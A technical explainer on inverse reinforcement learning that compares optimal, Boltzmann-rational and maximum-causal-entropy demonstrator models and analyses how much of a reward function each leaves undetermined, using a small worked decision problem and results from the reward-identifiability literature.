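# How much of a reward function can be recovered from optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators

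## Three models of how a demonstrator acts on its reward

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead searches for the reward function behind observed behaviour. The observed agent is called the demonstrator, or expert, and could be a taxi driver, a foraging animal or another program.

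Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it, an observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and of what it senses, and a model of the environment. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

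Part of the appeal is practical, because many people can scramble an egg on camera but nobody knows how to write down a reward for doing it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow this example from Christiano and colleagues and describe what they believe is the largest published application. A team working with Google Maps data fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

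Other researchers want the reward itself, to learn what a person or an animal cares about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward must then be correct, whereas a wrong reward does no harm in imitation as long as the demonstrator is imitated well.

Behaviour, however much of it is observed, reveals very little about a reward function without an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. A chess player who loses every game may be a poor player who wants to win or a superb one who wants to lose. Similarly, an agent that always takes the best action under a reward R behaves exactly like an agent that always takes the worst action under −R. The assumption about how rewards lead to actions is called the demonstrator model (many papers say "behavioural model"). Formally, it is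 a function that takes a reward function and returns a way of behaving, and an IRL algorithm is meant to invert it.

In practice, someone has to choose the demonstrator model before learning the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann studied learning both from the same data in 2018 and, as Skalse and Abate report, derived several impossibility theorems, showing that degenerate solutions are always available if the learner prefers the jointly simplest pair of reward and model. According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms use one of three models, in which the demonstrator is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises causal entropy.

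### A decision problem with two choices

All three models need the same groundwork. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and three further ingredients:

- transition probabilities τ, which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s,a,s′);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value.

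"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer who could watch a demonstrator forever, in every state, would learn only its policy, so idealised IRL is the problem of recovering R from π.

In a small deterministic example, action L leads from the starting state S to state A, and action R leads from S to state B. Both actions have reward 0. State A has two actions, each with reward 1. State B has two actions, one with reward 1.2 and the other with reward 0. Every action in A or B ends the episode, and the terminal state has value 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

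The value V_π(s) of a state s under a policy π is the average total discounted reward that an agent collects by following π from s onwards. The Q-function Q_π(s,a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. The advantage of a in s is Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s).

A star marks the versions for optimal behaviour, and these obey the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

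The expectation E is over the next state s′. Exactly one function satisfies the equation. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) in the state, so the optimal advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is zero for a best action and negative for every other action. It measures how much the agent loses by taking a if it acts optimally afterwards.

In the example, V* is 1 at A and 1.2 at B. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q*(S,L) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and Q*(S,R) = 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the advantage of L is −0.18.

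### The optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell worked with the plainest assumption, that the observed behaviour is optimal:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = max_a′ Q*(s,a′)

This demonstrator always takes R, because 1.08 is greater than 0.90, and then takes the action with reward 1.2. At A the two actions tie, so any mixture of them is optimal. A complete demonstrator model must therefore also specify how the demonstrator chooses between tied actions. An optimal demonstrator that takes every tied action with positive probability is "maximally supportive", a condition that matters when an observer draws inferences from the actions a demonstrator never takes.

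The model is hard to defend as a description of people. People make mistakes and have limited information, which is why, according to Skalse and Abate, many algorithms start from a different model. Rawat and Rust note that optimal behaviour is, ties aside, a fixed choice in each state, while in real data different individuals in the same observed state typically choose differently. Under the rewards above, a single recorded L at S has probability zero, so one mistaken L would make the observer rule out the true reward permanently.

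### The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

Ramachandran and Amir wanted a model that tolerates slips. Theirs makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

The number β > 0 is the inverse temperature and sets how strongly the demonstrator favours actions with higher Q*. With β close to 0 the choice is nearly uniformly random, and with a large β it is nearly always the best action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) writes the formula with the advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) in place of Q*. This gives the same probabilities, because V*(s) is the same for every action in the state and cancels between numerator and denominator. Only differences in value between actions in the same state therefore affect the choice.

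With β = 1, the demonstrator at S takes R with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.18)) = 0.545, a weak preference because the gap is only 0.18. With β = 10, the probability would be 0.858.

Ramachandran and Amir justify the formula by arguing that a demonstrator who wants the most total reward looks for the action with the highest Q*. Actions with higher Q* should therefore be more likely, and this effect should grow with the observer's trust in the demonstrator's skill. An exponential meets both requirements and, they add, is easy to reason with. Many other increasing functions would also meet them, so the reason for choosing the exponential is largely convenience. Their parameter also differs slightly in meaning from the usual β, because it represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator, while later work tends to treat it as a property of the demonstrator's own noise.

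They tested the model on two demonstrators that did not follow it. One had learned action values by trial and error but stopped short of the optimum. The other maximised its reward over only the next k steps. On random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is some evidence that the model is useful even when the demonstrator does not follow it, though Ng and Russell's algorithm was built for a demonstrator that makes no mistakes.

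### The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator

The third model grew out of work that assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. In deterministic environments, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The paper uses a map with three equally good routes between two places to show how this differs from a softmax over Q*. One route branches off at the start, and the other two share their first stretch before splitting. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The softmax over Q* gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, because it divides the probability at each junction.

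They also compared the models on GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a road network with over 300,000 segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the path model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the softmax over Q*, a small but statistically significant difference. The average log-probability of the drivers' routes differed more, at −6.85 for the path model and −7.91 for the softmax. Some of that gap may come from the fitting procedure, because the researchers considered only a restricted class of reasonably good routes for the path model.

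Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that applying the path formula unchanged when outcomes are random produces risk-seeking behaviour. A path with a large enough reward at the end gets a high probability even if reaching that reward takes luck, as though the agent could choose the random outcomes as well as its actions.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by changing what the model maximises. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen by the time it acts, so the randomness of the environment no longer counts. They select the policy with the greatest causal entropy among all those that reproduce certain averages in the demonstrations,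 such as how often the demonstrator meets each feature of the environment. They proved that this policy minimises the worst-case log-loss when predicting actions. Later papers often cite Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), for the model.

The resulting maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator also chooses by a softmax, but over a different Q-function:

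π(a|s) = exp(β Q_soft(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_soft(s,a′))

Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s,a))

The last two lines together are the soft Bellman equation, which is the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. Ziebart and colleagues observe in the 2010 paper that putting the maximum back gives the standard method for computing optimal behaviour. The log-sum-exp is always larger than the maximum. With n actions, the difference is at most (log n)/β, and it reaches that bound when all n actions tie.

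The MCE policy can equivalently be defined as the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s,a,s′) + α H(π(·|s)), where the entropy weight α is 1/β. Taken literally, this means the demonstrator values keeping its choices random as well as getting reward. That is an odd preference, and other readings are possible.

In the example with β = 1, the two actions at A are worth 1 each, so V_soft(A) = log(e + e) = 1.693. At B, V_soft(B) = log(exp(1.2) + exp(0)) = 1.463. Discounting gives Q_soft(S,L) = 1.524 and Q_soft(S,R) = 1.317, so the MCE demonstrator takes R with probability only 0.448. It prefers L, even though R has the higher Q* and is the optimal demonstrator's choice, because having more good actions raises a state's soft value, and A has two where B has one. These calculations set the soft value of the end of the episode to zero. If the end were a state with several idle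 actions, the log-sum-exp would give it a positive soft value, which would raise Q_soft equally for L and R and leave the probabilities unchanged.

In the late 1980s, before these equations appeared in machine learning, John Rust derived the same soft Bellman equation and choice probabilities for dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. In his model, each action carries an extra payoff that the agent sees and the observer does not, so choices look random to the observer even though the agent does not value randomness. If these hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution and are drawn afresh each time, averaging over them gives exactly a softmax over Q_soft. Rawat and Rust prefer this account, and write that it is not clear why individuals should care about the entropy of their own policy.

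The objection has force if the entropy term is meant to describe a motive. It has less force against Ziebart and colleagues' original use of entropy, which was as a principle for the statistician rather than a preference of the agent. No record of states and actions can distinguish the accounts, because they all lead to the same policy. They do differ in what a choice of L means. If the demonstrator has hidden payoffs, L was the best action at that moment, not a mistake.

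### One name for two models

Both noisy demonstrators choose by exponentiating a Q-value, which gives what physicists call a Boltzmann distribution. Many papers therefore call either model "Boltzmann", "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational", sometimes without saying which Q-function they mean. Readers can tell the models apart by the formula for the value of the next state. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, uses a maximum, and the MCE demonstrator uses a log-sum-exp. The two models coincide when an episode contains only one choice, which probably adds to the confusion.

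The terms and symbols are also inconsistent. In physics, a higher temperature means more disorder, so temperature ought to be 1/β, and Ramachandran and Amir use the word that way. Skalse and Abate call β itself the temperature parameter, although in their formula a larger β makes the choice sharper. α stands for β in one of these works and for 1/β in others.

| Work | What stands for β, the sharpness of choice | Further trap |
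|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | α | α is the observer's confidence in the demonstrator |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2010 | No separate symbol; larger rewards make choices sharper | "Softmax" means the log-sum-exp, not the choice probabilities |
| Skalse and colleagues | β, as "inverse temperature" | α is 1/β |
| Skalse and Abate | β for Boltzmann-rational, 1/α for MCE | β goes by the name "temperature parameter" |
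| Rawat and Rust | 1/σ | β is the discount factor |

### The three demonstrators in the example

With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the demonstrators behave as follows.

| State and action | Reward | Q* | Q_soft | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: L | 0 | 0.90 | 1.524 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.552 |
| S: R | 0 | 1.08 | 1.317 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.448 |
| A: either action | 1 | 1 | 1 | any split | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
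| B: better action | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| B: worse action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators behave identically in A and B, because nothing follows the choice and so Q_soft equals Q*. They differ only in S, where the demonstrator must also evaluate what follows the choice.

The calculations above derive behaviour from known rewards, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the observer has watched long enough to know every probability in one of the last three columns exactly, and also knows γ, β, the layout of the states and the type of demonstrator. How much of the reward column could the observer fill in?

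## How reward ambiguity is defined and compared

Even this well-informed observer could not determine a unique set of rewards for the column. Suppose L had a reward of 0.9 and both actions at A had a reward of 0, instead of 0 for L and 1 for each action at A. A reward of 1 one step later is worth 0.9 now, so the route through A would be worth as much as before, and all three demonstrators would take every action with the same probability as before. The observer therefore could not tell the two sets of rewards apart from the demonstrators' behaviour, however long they recorded it.

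Skalse and colleagues describe this leftover ambiguity by dividing all reward functions into non-overlapping classes. Let f be any function that maps a reward function to something an observer could learn, such as a policy. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This division is the invariance partition of f. An observer who learns f(R) perfectly can narrow the candidates only to the class that contains the true reward R.

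The definition assumes an ideal observer like the one above, who knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and β exactly. Real observers have finite recordings and estimates of everything else, so the partition gives the least ambiguity they can achieve. They also see only the states the demonstrator visits. Skalse and colleagues show that if a noisy demonstrator cannot reach some states, the rewards there can take any value without affecting the recordings.

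### The same partition can lead to opposite conclusions

The feasible reward set of an observed policy π is the set of rewards that would produce it under the model, {R : f(R) = π}. This set is one class of the partition, or is empty if no reward produces π.

Suppose a person's only decision is between tea and coffee. In one model, people take the drink they like more, and in a rival model, they take the drink they like less. In both, people with no preference pick at random. Both models therefore partition rewards into the same three classes, which are rewards that favour tea, rewards that favour coffee and ties. Yet an observer who sees the person always take tea will infer a preference for tea under the first model and for coffee under the second.

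Two models with equal partitions are therefore equally informative, but they need not agree. The two noisy demonstrators also have the same partition. In the running example with β = 1, the MCE demonstrator takes R with probability 0.448, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the same rewards would take it with probability 0.545. An observer who assumes the MCE demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational will therefore exclude the true rewards from the feasible set.

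### Comparing two sources of information

To compare two sources of information f and g, write f ⪯ g if any two rewards that agree on f also agree on g:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

When f ⪯ g, every class of f lies inside a class of g. The partition of f then refines that of g, and Skalse and colleagues say that f is "no more ambiguous" than g. If f is what the observer learns and g is what someone wants to compute, such as an optimal policy, f ⪯ g means that the learned reward is good enough for that purpose, because every reward consistent with the observations gives the right answer.

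Skalse and Abate prove that this condition is necessary for any learner that must be right for every possible true reward, even if it chooses the simplest reward in the class or the most probable under some prior. When R₁ and R₂ produce the same observations, the learner returns the same reward in both cases, and that reward cannot give the right g for both unless g(R₁) = g(R₂). A good prior can still make the learner right more often.

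If g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h, then g is at least as ambiguous as f (f ⪯ g), because any two rewards that give the same f also give the same g. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the reward determines Q*, Q* determines the advantages, and the advantages determine the action probabilities. Any change of reward that leaves Q* unchanged therefore leaves this demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. Likewise, any change of reward that leaves Q_soft unchanged leaves the MCE demonstrator's behaviour unchanged.

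### What a Q-function fixes

Two gamblers can bet on a fair coin. One gets a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing. The other likes betting itself and gets a reward of 5 either way. Both expect a reward of 5 from the bet, so they give it the same Q-value if everything else is equal.

Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution (S′ being the next state) for any change of reward that keeps the expected value for every state and action:

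E[R₁(s,a,s′)] = E[R₂(s,a,s′)]

This covers arbitrary changes to the rewards of transitions that never happen. In the running example, these are the only changes it covers, because the example is deterministic. L always leads to A, so the reward for L leading to B could be a million without any effect.

Their theorem about Q-functions is that Q_π determines the reward up to S′-redistribution, and up to nothing else. The proof takes the Bellman equation for a policy π and moves the reward to one side:

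E[R(s,a,s′)] = Q_π(s,a) − γ E[Q_π(s′,a′)]

Here a′ is the action that π takes in s′. The right-hand side depends only on Q_π, π, γ and the transition probabilities, so Q_π determines the expected reward of every state and action. Conversely, the Bellman equation depends on R only through these expected rewards and has exactly one solution, so they determine Q_π. Two reward functions therefore have the same Q_π exactly when they give the same expected reward for every state and action.

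The argument also works for Q*, with a maximum in the last term, and for Q_soft, with a log-sum-exp. In the running example, an observer could recover the reward of L from Q* as 0.90 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, or from Q_soft as 1.524 − 0.9 × 1.693 = 0. But observers of behaviour see action probabilities, which are compatible with many more rewards than Q-values are.

### Shaping, scaling and optimality-preserving changes

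Moving the reward from A to L, as above, is a case of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with Φ = 0 at terminal states. Setting Φ(A) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 to the reward of L and subtracts 1 from both actions at A. Whatever the agent gains on entering a state, it pays back with interest on leaving, and after discounting the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so the total return of every path from s changes by −Φ(s). Every Q(s,a) and V(s) therefore drops by Φ(s), and the advantages, being differences between them, stay the same.

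Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. The best actions stay best, but every value gap is also multiplied by c. For both noisy demonstrators, doubling the rewards has exactly the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so an observer who doesn't already know β can't learn the scale of the rewards.

The widest class here consists of the optimality-preserving transformations, which keep the set of optimal actions in every state and may change everything else. To construct one, choose a new value Ψ(s) for each state, with Ψ = 0 at terminal states, and then any reward R₂ that satisfies

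E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. The condition is the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour in another form. It makes Ψ the optimal value function of R₂ and keeps the old best actions best. With Ψ(S) = 4, Ψ(A) = 3 and Ψ(B) = 2, for instance, action R needs a reward of 4 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, while L can have any reward below 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3.

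The table applies each change to the running example.

| | Original | Shaped, Φ(A) = 1 | Doubled | Optimality-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of L at S | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward of R at S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Reward of either action at A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward of the better action at B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Reward of the worse action at B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Size of the value gap at S | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
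| Size of the value gap at B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

In a problem that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a case of potential shaping. If Φ equals k in every state, shaping adds γk − k = −(1 − γ)k to each reward, so adding a constant c requires k = −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to Φ = −10 and raises the value of every state by 10.

When episodes end, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy, because the potential Φ must be 0 at the end. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can stop now for a reward of 1, or take an extra step without reward and then stop for 1. Stopping now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent should stop. If 1 is added to every reward before the end, stopping now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should wait.

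Shaping also appears in the literature with the opposite sign, as V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. This is the expected shaping term with Φ = −V, and it comes straight out of the Bellman equation, since Q* = A* + V*:

E[R(s,a,s′)] = A*(s,a) + V*(s) − γ E[V*(s′)]

On average, then, every reward consists of its own optimal advantages plus a shaping term with Φ = −V*. Shaping with Φ = V* cancels that term and leaves only the advantages. In the running example these are −0.18 for L, −1.2 for the worse action at B and 0 for everything else. The sign convention doesn't affect which rewards are equivalent up to shaping, because Φ is arbitrary, but it matters when reading a state's value off the shaping term. Under the convention γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a positive Φ(s) lowers the value of s.

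From the narrowest to the widest, the transformations line up as follows:

1. no change at all;
2. potential shaping alone, or S′-redistribution alone;
3. potential shaping and S′-redistribution combined;
4. both of these combined with positive linear scaling;
5. optimality-preserving transformations.

Each class contains all those on the lines above it. Skalse and Abate prove that the class on the fourth line consists of exactly the changes that preserve the ranking of all policies by expected return. The fifth class is larger because it also includes changes like the one in the table's last column, where the gap at S grows while the gap at B shrinks. No combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling can do this, because any such combination multiplies both gaps by the same number.

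The two classes on the second line are not comparable with each other. Suppose one observer knows Q* and another knows the total return of every complete episode. Moving reward from A to L changes Q* at A but does not change any episode's total. Replacing the first gambler's 10 and 0 with 5 and 5 changes the totals but not Q*. Each observer therefore knows something the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source leaves alone.

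### Rewards that ignore the next state

S′-redistribution exists only because the reward can depend on the next state. If R depends only on the state and action, the expected reward equals R, so a Q-function determines R. Earlier work on ambiguity often restricted the reward in this way. Skalse and Abate report that Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and that Cao and colleagues (2021), who studied MCE demonstrators, let it depend on the state and action.

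Skalse and colleagues note that it usually makes little difference to a task designer whether the reward depends on the next state, s′, because extra states can record what happened and carry the reward. For an observer inferring the reward from recordings that lack those extra states, leaving out s′ assumes that the demonstrator does not care which outcome follows an action. The observer would then mistake a gambler who wants to win a coin flip for one who likes betting, and the two will behave differently once the coin is biased.

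What happens to potential shaping under this restriction is easy to get wrong. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) usually depends on the next state, so when outcomes are random, most shaped rewards are no longer functions of state and action alone. Skalse and colleagues accordingly write that the restriction removes some of the available shaping in most decision problems, though none in deterministic ones. Skalse and Abate point out that the picture changes if one considers shaping and S′-redistribution together. Shaping can take the reward outside the restricted set, and S′-redistribution can bring it back by averaging over the next state:

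R₂(s,a) = R₁(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This works for every Φ. Both steps preserve the advantages, so the combined change does too. Even if a learner considers only state-action rewards, one number per state remains undetermined. Rewards that depend on the state alone are less ambiguous, because the added term would have to be equal for all actions in a state.

With n non-terminal states and m actions in each, a reward function has nm expected rewards, and shaping can shift n of them freely. That leaves n(m − 1) numbers that neither shaping nor S′-redistribution can change. The running example has six expected rewards and three of these unchangeable numbers, which can be written as the sizes of the value gaps: 0.18 at S, 0 at A and 1.2 at B.

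## What an optimal demonstrator leaves undetermined

An observer of an optimal demonstrator learns which value gaps are zero but not how large the others are, no matter how much data they collect. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* traces to Russell's 1998 paper.

### The feasible set in one formula

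Write r(s,a) for the expected reward and g(s,a) for the size of the value gap, −A*(s,a). The split of a reward into a shaping term and its optimal advantages then reads

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − g(s,a)

where V is the optimal value function. If the demonstrator is optimal, g is zero for every action it takes and at least zero for every other action. Every reward that explains the behaviour therefore has this form.

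Conversely, we can compute a reward r from the formula using any number V(s) for each state, with 0 at terminal states, and any non-negative g that is zero for the observed actions. The largest value of r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] over the actions is then V(s), so V is the optimal value function of r and the observed actions are optimal for r. V has the same role here as Ψ in an optimality-preserving transformation.

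A feasible reward is thus obtained by starting with a zero reward, applying any reward shaping, and subtracting a penalty of any size for the actions that the demonstrator avoids. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats the value term as reward shaping, and extends the feasible set to observers who don't know the discount factor. For them, the set contains pairs of a reward and a horizon.

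*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) credits Ng and Russell with an implicit form of the feasible set and Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the explicit form. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) gives a compact version of the implicit form, in which a reward is feasible if no action has a positive advantage under the observed policy. This form is convenient for testing a candidate reward, while the explicit form is convenient for generating candidates.

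### Ng and Russell's inequality

Ng and Russell's condition applies to rewards that depend only on the state. Relabel the actions so that a₁ is the observed action in every state, and let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state after action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. All actions in a state earn the same reward, so one action can be better than another only because of where it leads. Optimality therefore requires P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every row, where V is the value of the observed policy. Since V = R + γP_a₁V, V equals (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, and substituting this gives

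(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality means that deviating once and then returning to the observed behaviour never leads to states that are worth more on average. The inverse matrix is the sum I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, which gives the discounted future visits to each state. Each row of the inequality compares the visits that follow a₁ with those that follow a, weighted by the rewards.

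In the running example, the only restriction is that B must have at least as much reward as A, so the reward of S can be anything. Both actions at B end the episode, so a reward that depends only on the state cannot make one of them better than the other. If an observer knew that the demonstrator takes every optimal action, no state-only reward would fit.

### Rewards that make every policy optimal

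R = 0 satisfies Ng and Russell's inequality whatever the demonstrator does, because every policy is optimal when the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Any constant reward also makes every policy optimal in a problem that never ends, but when episodes can end at different times, only zero is guaranteed to. Every episode in the running example takes two steps, so any constant works there.

This degenerate family includes more than constant rewards. Any reward with g = 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, and the explicit formula leaves one free number per non-terminal state. Suppose both actions at A have a reward of 1, both actions at B have 2, L has −0.9 and R has −1.8. Every path from S then has a total discounted reward of 0, even though the individual rewards differ.

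Whether degenerate rewards are feasible depends on what the observer knows about ties. If the observer knows only that the policy is optimal, an action the demonstrator never takes might be as good as those it takes. Then g can be zero for that action, and a degenerate reward is always feasible.

A maximally supportive demonstrator takes every optimal action, so any action it avoids must be strictly worse (g > 0). In the running example, under a constant reward this demonstrator would sometimes take L and sometimes the worse action at B. It does neither, so the observer can exclude constant rewards. If a demonstrator uses every action in every state, however, all its gaps are zero and only degenerate rewards are feasible.

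Even after degenerate rewards are excluded, the gap g can be arbitrarily small. A reward with gaps of a billionth at S and B is still feasible and explains the behaviour as well as the true reward does, but it is useless for telling a serious mistake from a trivial one.

### What a maximally supportive demonstrator reveals

Skalse and colleagues prove (their Theorem 3.2) that a maximally supportive optimal policy, which takes every optimal action with positive probability, determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. The set of all optimal policies determines the reward to the same extent. Two rewards are related by such a transformation exactly when they have the same optimal actions in every state.

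The framework requires the assumption about ties because it divides rewards into non-overlapping classes. Without the assumption, the zero reward would be feasible both for a demonstrator that always takes L and for one that always takes R, so their feasible sets would overlap.

A second assumption is that the demonstrator's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, the demonstrator could in principle encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability it gives one of the tied actions at A. Skalse and colleagues exclude such schemes, and Skalse and Abate ignore these probabilities by treating an optimal policy as a set of actions for each state.

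Suppose instead that the demonstrator breaks ties by taking whichever optimal action comes first in a list, and that the observer knows this. At A the demonstrator takes only the first action. The observer cannot tell whether the other action is equally good or worse, and so cannot determine the set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 51) that every rule for selecting among optimal actions leaves this set undetermined, except the rule of taking them all.

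This is because, if the rule omits some optimal action under a reward R₁, we can use the explicit formula to construct a reward R₂ whose optimal actions are exactly those the rule selected under R₁. If the rule selects all of these actions under R₂, then R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour but have different optimal policies. If it omits another action, we can repeat the construction starting from R₂. The set of selected actions shrinks each time but can never be empty, so the process must end with two such rewards.

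A learner that wrongly assumes maximal support will treat some optimal actions as suboptimal. Skalse and colleagues consider this error mild if the goal is only to find an optimal policy, because the learned reward never makes a suboptimal action optimal. Skalse and Abate require the learned reward to have exactly the right set of optimal policies, and they prove that the model is not robust to any misspecification under that requirement.

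### Five dimensions out of six

If a maximally supportive demonstrator in the running example takes R at S, both actions at A and the better action at B, the observer can conclude three things about the six expected rewards:

- r(A, one action) = r(A, other action)
- r(B, better) > r(B, worse)
- r(S,R) + 0.9 r(B, better) > r(S,L) + 0.9 r(A, either action)

The equation removes one dimension and the inequalities remove none, so the feasible set is five-dimensional. Three dimensions are the values of S, A and B, which shaping can change freely. The other two are the gaps at S and B, which can be any positive numbers. This count assumes that the observer also knows the policy at A, which an optimal demonstrator starting at S never visits.

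In general, the dimension is the number of non-terminal states plus the number of avoided actions. Only ties between optimal actions reduce it. If the two actions at A had different rewards, the demonstrator would take a single action in each state. The feasible set would then have all six dimensions, because the observer would have learned only inequalities, no equations.

Because the gaps are unknown, the ranking of suboptimal policies is also undetermined. With the true gaps, taking L falls short of the optimal policy by 0.18, and taking R followed by the worse action at B falls short by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Gaps of 1 at S and 0.5 at B fit the same behaviour, but they change the shortfalls to 1 and 0.45, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, an optimal demonstrator leaves the ranking of some policies undetermined.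 Particular rewards can be exceptions. For instance, if the demonstrator shows that all actions are optimal everywhere, all policies must be equally good.

### How algorithms choose within the set

Most algorithms must return a single reward, so they add a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell propose choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. Their linear program maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of each reward. An optional penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the rewards favours simple reward functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

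The table shows the results of applying this rule, adapted to rewards that depend on the action, to the running example. Every reward must lie between −1.2 and 1.2, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

| | True reward | λ = 0 | λ between 1 and 1.9 | λ above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L at S | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| R at S | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action at A | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action at B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
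| Worse action at B | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the gap at S | 0.18 | 4.56 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Size of the gap at B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the rule turns the demonstrator's weak preference at S into its strongest one. A moderate penalty gives the right gap at B, but only because the cap happens to equal the true reward there. A large penalty makes the reward zero again. The demonstrator behaves the same way in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from λ, which the observer chose.

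Another approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the observer believes in advance. Ramachandran and Amir combine a prior with the demonstrator's actions to obtain a posterior distribution. With a maximally supportive demonstrator, the observed set of actions has probability one under every feasible reward and zero under every other reward. Bayes' rule therefore eliminates the infeasible rewards and leaves the relative probabilities of the feasible ones unchanged. A feasible reward that was three times as probable as another beforehand is still three times as probable afterwards, so any preference between them comes from the prior and not from the recording.

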